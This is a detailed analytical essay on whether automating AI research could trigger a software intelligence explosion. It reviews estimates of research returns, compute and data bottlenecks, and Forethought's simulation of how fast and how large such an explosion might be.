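By this standard, Moore's law is a poor example for Thorstad's argument. Research productivity fell eighteenfold, so keeping up a steady pace took eighteen times as much effort, or a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which implies an r of about 5, far above the threshold. His figures for farming seem to give much less support to the idea of an explosion. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Returns evidently vary a great deal between fields, so modellers need evidence from AI research itself.

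Thorstad also warns, correctly, that even mildly diminishing returns become severe over many rounds of self-improvement, but the AI workforce compounds as well. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then after efficiency has risen a millionfold, maintaining the original percentage growth rate takes 100,000 times as much research effort. But there is a million times as much AI labour, so the growth rate is about four times as high as at the start. If β is 0.75, the effort required rises 32 millionfold, and the growth rate falls to about an eighth of its original level.

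Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, weather prediction and protein folding. He adds that if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. The chess result partly reflects the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. The argument also does little to undermine L = CA, in which better software only has to reduce the compute needed to run each AI researcher. It does count against treating a millionfold gain in efficiency as a millionfold gain in intelligence.

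Thorstad's best point is that the returns may not last. He criticises Chalmers for supporting the proportionality thesis with a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The same criticism applies to a modeller who measures r over a few years of human research and holds it constant through a millionfold improvement. If β rises as the easy discoveries run out, r could start above 1 and fall below it.

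A large explosion could still happen first. Suppose β is 0.5 for the first ten doublings and 0.75 after that, with λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of four months as before. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in two and a half years, and then its growth begins to slow. Growth returns to its original pace a little over four years after full automation, when efficiency has risen about 100,000-fold in total.

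## Estimating the returns to AI research

In the standard equation, fully automated software research accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. No company has fully automated AI research yet, so modellers estimate r from past human research.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When a technology and the research effort behind it both grow exponentially, r is the ratio of their growth rates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show the calculation for the US economy, using data that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had put together. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41 per cent a year. The research workforce grew by 5.15 per cent a year. So

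r = 1.41 / 5.15 ≈ 0.27

With returns this low, doubling the research workforce raises productivity by only about 21 per cent in the long run.

The formula gives an answer for any two things that grow steadily, whether or not one causes the other. To look for a causal connection, Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the yearly figures. Their best estimate of r was about 0.25, close to the simple ratio, but they couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity. The two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that 66 years of data are only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. Most people believe that research raises productivity, but that belief has to rest on other evidence.

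### Estimates for software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers record how much each update raises its Elo rating, and they know that doubling its computing time raises the rating by about 99 points. Erdil and colleagues could therefore convert a decade of rating improvements into gains in efficiency. They measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of their results, gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold, but a 95 per cent range would run from about 0.5 to 1.1.

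For each of four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started with a wide range of plausible values for r and narrowed it using that average and the number of people publishing papers in the field. With a single data point, they couldn't test whether the equation fits.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Data on progress | Central estimate of r |
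|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Research spending divided by wages | Yearly, 1948–2014 | 0.25 |
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | Every update, 2013–2024 | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | One average rate | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | One average rate | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | One average rate | 1.6 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | Authors of papers | One average rate | 3.5 |

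The 90 per cent range for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4, and none of the four estimates above 1 is statistically significant. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because its data are much better. The computer vision estimate is about the compute needed to train a system, while the reinforcement learning estimate is about how much practice a system needs. An automated research workforce would grow with the efficiency of running AI, which neither estimate measures.

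Forethought started from these estimates and adjusted them by judgement. It allowed up to a factor of two for improvements that the figures leave out, such as better ways of using a model after training, and perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. This gave an r of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because researchers had more computing power every year in the past and would find progress harder with a fixed stock of chips. These are all rough guesses, and most of the original estimates were already within a factor of two of the threshold.

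### Newer estimates for AI

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, again using publications to measure research effort. Chan and colleagues report that their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold, but the ranges for the other two subfields start below it, at 0.7 and 0.4. These estimates don't independently confirm the earlier work, because Ho co-wrote it and the method is the same.

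The separate exponents behind these ratios look wrong. The average λ across the three subfields is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, progress should become less than twice as fast. The ratio could still be about right, but the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues use the average exponents to calculate that progress would become ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, if nothing else limited it. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, it would take about three years.

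Counting papers also leaves out computing power, so Ho and Whitfill made another calculation for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, which is roughly its share of the research budget. On that basis, research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold:

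r = ln 3 / ln 3.2 ≈ 0.95

The estimated return of 1.2 to 1.9 applies when staff and compute grow together. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips is fixed and only the AI workforce grows. If labour provides a third of the research input, and a given percentage increase in labour always has the same effect, the feedback is only a third as strong. Dividing by three gives a return of 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold. The size of this correction depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute, which nobody has measured reliably.

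### Whose research to count

A list of papers on language models leaves out much of the work that improved them. For example, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, uses shortcuts between layers called residual connections, which owe a lot to research on computer vision. But adding every computer vision paper would include much work that had nothing to do with language.

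Bloom and colleagues had run into the same problem. They wanted to include the falling price of light in their study but gave up, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall and they could not find a way to add up the research behind them.

Leaving out some research biases the estimate of r only if the missing part grew at a different rate from the rest. University research has probably grown more slowly than research inside AI companies. If so, OpenAI's figures overstate the growth of the effort behind its progress, and the true r is higher than estimated. Defining a new field narrowly has a similar effect, because a field that starts with a handful of people can grow very quickly in percentage terms.

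Other omissions could make the estimates of r too high. Companies now spend billions of dollars on training data, and a count of published authors leaves out most of the people who write and check it. If spending on data has grown faster than the number of authors, r is lower than estimated.

### What counts as progress

Estimates of how fast software improves are even less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates for the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Most are several-fold a year, but their error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Few developers publish how much compute they use, and no benchmark stays useful long enough to show a long-term trend. Some of the statistical models also assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. According to Whitfill, dropping that assumption could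 lower the growth rate in one influential study by up to a factor of nine.

Ho, who wrote that article, has a personal best guess of tenfold a year, including later stages of training, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Replacing threefold with tenfold in the OpenAI calculation raises r from about 0.95 to 2, and the ends of the range give 0.6 and 3.4. Changing this one input can therefore put r on either side of the threshold, even with the same data on research effort.

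A tenfold yearly gain also seems too fast to come from algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies about a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, which is hard to believe given how similar their designs are. One explanation is better data. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most "algorithmic" progress has come from cleaning up training text, choosing a better mixture of it, and generating examples aimed at the skills developers want.

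Some of that gain comes from how researchers count compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, but that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A fixed stock of chips would have to supply the compute for both models.

The other explanation is that some algorithms help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, with different amounts of compute. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When they extrapolated to 10^23 operations, about the size of GPT-3's training run, the total efficiency gain was more than 20,000-fold. Most of it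 came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data.

If this is right, measured efficiency would have kept rising for years after those two discoveries even if researchers had found nothing else, because companies kept building larger systems. The standard calculation counts all of that rise as the result of research, so it overestimates what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

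Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's experiments show conclusively that the usual model is wrong, because it assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Ho is more cautious. The largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating across five more orders of magnitude.

Even if the result holds, it may reflect what researchers were looking for more than what they could have found. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies developed algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With fixed compute, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Past data can't show how much they would find, because the companies have never had to look for such algorithms.

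### From human to automated research

Even a perfect measurement of past returns would cover only research done by people, and it may not hold for automated researchers. Economists have mostly tested the Jones equation where research effort and technology grow by a few per cent a year, but an automated workforce could grow by orders of magnitude. The equation also puts no limit on how much work can happen at once, so it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress immediately. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

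There is a little direct evidence on automated research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People working on this problem need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. They seem to have run out of easy discoveries, which implies that their returns diminish much faster than people's. However, these results come from a single run on one task, and newer models may get further.

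AI could also do better than the historical figures suggest. The usual calculation treats a more capable system as equivalent to some number of ordinary researchers. If a very large number of mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, as Chan and colleagues point out, the calculation would underestimate the value of gains in capability.

### Experiments that could settle it

More statistical analysis of the same records probably won't help much, because compute, staff and data all grew together. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would separate their effects. In one, researchers would get randomly chosen compute budgets, and the experimenters would compare how many useful discoveries were made with small and large budgets. If researchers with small budgets did almost as well, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle. In other experiments, only the training data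 would change, to measure how much of the progress comes from data. Others would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could randomly vary both staff and compute between teams. This would be expensive, so they also propose running the experiment with AI labour instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, and surveys about AI's effect on productivity have a poor record, but managers at least make similar choices when they divide up a budget.

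Only a handful of companies can afford the most informative experiments, which test a method in training runs at the largest scale. Some of the missing information could be obtained without experiments, because the companies already know how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and how much compute they have used to train models since 2024. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report such figures.

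### The 15 per cent threshold

The 15 per cent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026, comes from the condition

r × g × 6.5 > 1

The variable g is the proportional increase in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figure 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). If r is 1, g must be above 1/6.5. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

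The 6.5 comes from comparing many models' scores with their training compute. It is the better measured of the two inputs, but using it requires assuming that an improvement in algorithms has the same effect as an equal increase in compute. Gundlach's results cast doubt on this assumption.

The evidence for the value of r is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues calculated r by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research effort. For efficiency, they used a 2024 estimate that it triples every year, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. They put growth in research effort at threefold a year too, because staff and chips have each grown at about that rate. They left out the compute that companies use to run AI for their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Including this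 compute would make research effort grow faster, which would lower r and raise the threshold, unless efficiency had also started to grow faster.

The threshold depends heavily on r. It would be about 13 per cent at Ho and Whitfill's lowest central estimate of r, 1.2, and about 8 per cent at their highest, 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9 per cent, which is above the lower of these thresholds.

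The 9 per cent comes from spreading a fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with its coding agent in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points come from a different model. If the true gain was only twofold, the return falls to about 4 per cent a point. And the survey was about people's work, while g should measure the productivity of research as a whole, which also depends on compute. So 9 per cent is probably an overestimate of the average return since February 2025.

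The current return could, however, be higher than the average. If AI's help rose from nothing to twofold over the first 12 points and from twofold to fourfold over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the return over the last four would be 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't have the measurements to rule this out, and they think the return has been rising.

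## Limits from compute, data and tasks that resist automation

If AI took over AI research, a company's research workforce could grow enormously while its chips, data and human staff stayed about the same. Chan and colleagues give a rough idea of the scale. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models generated about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. If expert-level AI takes about as much computing power to run as today's systems, OpenAI has enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

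The standard equation turns all that extra labour into faster progress, but progress would be slower if most of the new researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas on.

### How a model represents a scarce input

Economists usually handle this problem with a constant-elasticity production function, which combines two inputs into one measure of research effort. With equal weights on the computing power used for experiments, E, and research labour, L, it is

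F = (½E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F then replaces L in the Jones equation. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. It is a different quantity from the σ in Aghion and colleagues' condition. The formula is undefined when σ is exactly 1, but as σ approaches 1, F approaches the square root of E × L.

Suppose E and L both start at 1, and a company then gets 100 times as much labour with no more compute:

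- If σ is 2, research effort is (½ + ½ × 10)², a gain of about 30-fold.
- If σ is 1, it is the square root of 100, a gain of 10-fold.
- If σ is 0.5, it is 1 / (½ + ½ × 0.01), a gain of 1.98-fold.

In the last case, research effort can at most double. The table adds larger amounts of labour and a value of σ just below 1.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
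| 100 | 30 | 10 | 7.5 | 1.98 |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 1,000 | 88 | 2 |
| Any amount | No limit | No limit | At most 512 | At most 2 |

Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With complements, the scarcer input sets a ceiling, but that ceiling can be very high. A σ of 0.9, for example, rules out endless acceleration but still allows a great deal of acceleration.

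Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when a software intelligence explosion is possible for different values of σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, that r must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. They think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

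### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. When chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per employee. They collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, and on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek for later parts of that period. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

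The first of two fits to the data treats raw compute as the input to research and gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

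The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while training runs grew so fast that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive relative to wages. As compute became cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if it could replace labour. But if they could easily have used labour instead of the more expensive experiments, they should have shifted their spending towards staff, which they didn't do. Which result holds therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs.

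Both estimates have serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant fraction would give the same σ, but both estimates could be wrong if the fraction changed over time. The second is especially vulnerable to this error, because assuming a constant fraction means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data. The one-third figure is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments the other 90 per cent.

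The first estimate has better data behind it but fails a simple check. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ roughly unchanged, but it moved from 2.58 to −0.10. The estimate also depends on how one measures the price of compute. With a different method, σ fell to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar to their main result, but it is on the other side of the threshold that is decisive under their own conditions. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

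### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Small experiments can be misleading. Anyone who had tested the transformer only in Gundlach's smallest training runs would have badly underestimated its advantage at larger scales. But as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs using scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a large model's error from the errors of smaller ones.

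Being able to extrapolate from small experiments isn't enough to remove the bottleneck, however. Whitfill and Wu model this ability as a factor x. If an experiment a thousandth of the size of a frontier run is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000 and the company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But if x stays at 1,000, the number of experiments still doesn't grow when labour does, and the condition for an explosion is unchanged. To change that condition, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

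Better algorithms might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that fell as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher, both inputs would grow together. Research effort would grow in proportion, whatever the value of σ, and the condition would again be that r is above 1. Whitfill and Wu's second version leaves this out because it assumes that companies use better algorithms to make their frontier models more capable, which requires more ambitious experiments. A company could instead keep testing ideas on models of the same capability, using less compute each time, but some of what it learned might not apply to more capable systems. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could move towards methods that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments.

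Compute could also limit how useful the discoveries are. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving A further adds nothing until the company gets more chips. A huge automated workforce could then keep finding better algorithms that nobody had the hardware to use.

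### Data

Most equations for an intelligence explosion leave out data. Cunningham and colleagues add it as an input to capability, alongside algorithms and training compute. If data and effective compute are complements, capability levels off when the supply of data stops growing, however efficient the algorithms become. Nobody can yet estimate σ for data as Whitfill and Wu did for compute, because there are hardly any figures for what companies spend on data.

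The evidence is indirect. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. Companies also train models on demonstrations by human experts, but experts may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have avoided both problems by using reinforcement learning, which should also suit much of AI research because the results are quick to check. In biology, the feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data could therefore limit AI's abilities in many fields without stopping the feedback loop in AI research.

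Researchers disagree about what past progress implies for data limits. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues argued that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck. If Millidge is right that most of the progress came from better data, future progress depends heavily on whether AI can produce that data itself. Cunningham and colleagues think that cleaning up training text gives a one-off gain, but that AI could help design new tasks for models to practise on.

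### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models human labour as the scarce input. The paper divides AI research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α, and treats the tasks as complements with a σ of 0.61. Even with unlimited AI labour, the tasks left to people then limit research to at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could do alone. When σ is 0.61, the outer exponent is about 2.6, close to the 3 that Davidson guessed. The ceiling is about 6-fold when AI can do half the tasks, 370-fold at 90 per cent and 130,000-fold at 99 per cent.

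Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. If we take 26 per cent as α, unlimited AI labour would only about double the company's research. But with the share rising that fast, the remaining tasks won't hold research back for long unless they are much harder.

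The ceiling depends heavily on σ. Tadepalli took the value 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of the economy, and values like it draw on estimates of how well machines replace labour in the economy as a whole, not on AI research. The paper also considers values from 0 to 0.83. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, these would put the ceiling between 10-fold and more than 700,000-fold.

Unlike Aghion and colleagues' model with a steady rate of automation, Tadepalli's can produce an explosion without full automation, because the share of automated tasks depends on the level of technology. Faster progress then brings faster automation, which speeds up progress again. This requires two things:

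- Efficiency has to grow faster than research effort, as in the usual condition on r. Otherwise a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks without supplying enough extra AI labour.
- The ceiling set by human tasks also has to rise faster than research effort. Otherwise the people doing those tasks hold everything back.

To estimate how fast the ceiling rises, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. From the human completion times of 96 METR tasks, Tadepalli then calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. After removing the horizon growth that comes from extra training compute, Tadepalli finds that the ceiling rises 3.45 times as fast as research effort, above the threshold of 1. The ratio for efficiency is only 1.07. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of 200,000 random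 draws, and efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 per cent of them.

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so a shortage of compute could prevent an explosion even in draws where both conditions hold. The finding that human tasks are the lesser obstacle is also weaker than it looks, because the lengths of METR's tasks may not be typical of research, and a longer time horizon won't help with work that is hard for reasons other than its length.

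AI companies have better evidence on which tasks AI has yet to automate. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. Other results are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This is some evidence that AI's research taste is improving, though Anthropic was testing its own model.

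### What AI researchers name as bottlenecks

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were at universities. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate research, the possible obstacles, and the risks.

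Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who mentioned compute thought engineers would solve the problem by building more of it, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth. In 15 interviews, people distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty. One PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but that models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

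Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have a stronger incentive to believe in them.

The interviews are better evidence of what researchers worry about than of how common each worry is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. One author sorted the answers into themes without a second person checking the sorting. Participants did not have to estimate how much a bottleneck would slow research, so the 11 mentions of compute can't be turned into a value of σ. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic reported in 2026.

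### Limits in people and organisations

Other researchers think the main limits lie outside AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously. But they argue that how fast society is transformed will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and hospitals found faster ways to test the drugs. Two of the three made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

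People who hold this view mainly dispute the elasticity of economic output to AI capability, which is how much more the world produces when AI improves by a given amount. Cunningham and colleagues have little direct evidence about its size. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. A low elasticity would weaken the feedback loop through revenue and investment. It would not stop a software intelligence explosion inside a company that used its own AI for research, because that research doesn't depend on hospitals or regulators changing how they work.

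Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and this does affect that loop. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks with checkable answers, so α in Tadepalli's model is lower than time horizons suggest. In Kapoor and colleagues' first tests, AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. Chan and colleagues, however, cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

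## Delays, ceilings and the speed of an explosion

If shortages of compute, data and human staff don't stop AI research from accelerating once AI does all of it, progress might double in speed and then level off, or it might pass through a decade of advances within months. To forecast which, we need to know not only that r is above 1 but also how fast research goes at the start, how long each round of improvement takes, and how much improvement is still possible.

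### A simulation of the first year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate software progress from the day an AI company fully automates its research. They assume the company can then replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much research labour. Its computing power stays fixed. They set the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, so a shortage of compute slows research without capping its speed.

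The simulation is only four lines of code. Each step doubles the quality of the software and then works out how long the next doubling will take:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the elasticity of progress with respect to the amount of labour working in parallel. The r in this formula is the return when only labour grows, so it already accounts for the fixed stock of chips. If p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, the next doubling takes about 3 per cent less time. r falls by a constant amount after each doubling, reaching zero when software hits its limits.

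A doubling here can come from more capable AI as well as more efficient AI, and the simulation puts the recent doubling time at three months. The inputs have these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research labour, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
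| Elasticity to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers. Their estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so a fivefold speed-up from software alone means software improves ten times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up, such as fewer bugs, separately, the figure for software was 28. The standard equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than all three figures, because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy discoveries.

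For r, they started with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. As in Forethought's earlier estimate, they raised the figure for more capable AI and for improvements made after the main training run, this time to 4, and lowered it for the fixed number of chips, this time to 3. They then made two further reductions:

- They lowered it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on ever larger hardware.
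- They lowered it to 1.2 because people will have used up more of the easy discoveries by about 2030.

The reduction for the fixed number of chips is surprisingly small, given that labour has only half the weight in their own equation. They argue that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't run many more experiments of that size than they used to. Somebody who disagreed might halve r at that step, which would bring the final figure to about 0.8, below the threshold.

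The distance to the limits is the least certain input. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assumes that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency by about four factors of ten, with a range of two to six. Human learning could also be far from optimal. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one a second. The rule developers use for language models calls for about 20 pieces of data per connection, and correcting this shortfall could add four or five more factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden added guesses for better data, better learning algorithms and several other gains, which brought the total to between four and fourteen factors of ten beyond human learning. They cut the upper figure to ten because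 it seemed extreme and they might have counted some gains twice. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as one year of progress.

### What the results depend on

The simulation gives a 57 per cent chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one year and an 18 per cent chance of compressing at least ten. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

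The table shows how much of this comes from the feedback loop by comparing the full simulation with one in which progress continues at its initial speed. Because software accounts for only half of normal progress, it has to improve six times as fast as usual to produce three years of overall progress in one. The initial speed-up is at least that large in 60 per cent of draws.

| Outcome | Full simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
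|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same in both columns because the draws in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows. These results therefore depend mostly on the estimate of the initial speed-up. The feedback loop has a much larger effect on the chance of a very fast burst lasting a few months.

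With every input at its median, software progress starts at eight times its old speed, peaks at nearly eleven times after about five months, and falls below eight times after nine months. The first year brings about 4.4 years of overall progress, compared with four if the speed had stayed constant. Starting with an r of 1.2 makes little difference here because r soon falls below 1.

### An objection to the formal presentation

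After Davidson posted the paper on an online forum, one reader objected that so much formal detail could make guesses look like evidence. The paper suggests, for example, that better data could make learning between 3 and 300 times as efficient. The reader asked why the upper figure wasn't 3,000 or 3 million, and found no argument in the paper that ruled those out.

Davidson agreed that the limits were much more uncertain than the simulation allowed, but argued that writing down the equations makes the assumptions easier to see and lets readers enter their own numbers. When he raised the upper limit on gains beyond human learning from ten orders of magnitude to sixteen, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years in one hardly changed. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the estimates for very large explosions.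 The chance of a smaller one depends more on the initial speed-up, for which a very small survey provides some evidence.

Forethought calls the model a "glorified" back-of-the-envelope calculation and says its exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". The model leaves out growth in computing power, which would speed up progress, and the possibilities that present methods stop working soon after automation or that AI discovers a radically better approach. In a version that starts before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, but that version also uses more generous values for r and for the distance to the limits.

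### The time needed to train a successor

In the main simulation, better software immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In practice, a company often has to train a new system before it benefits from a discovery. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that retraining makes an explosion take about three times as long if training runs initially last 100 days, and about twice as long if they initially last 30. Except with very extreme inputs, the explosion takes more than ten months with 100-day runs and more than seven months with 30-day runs.

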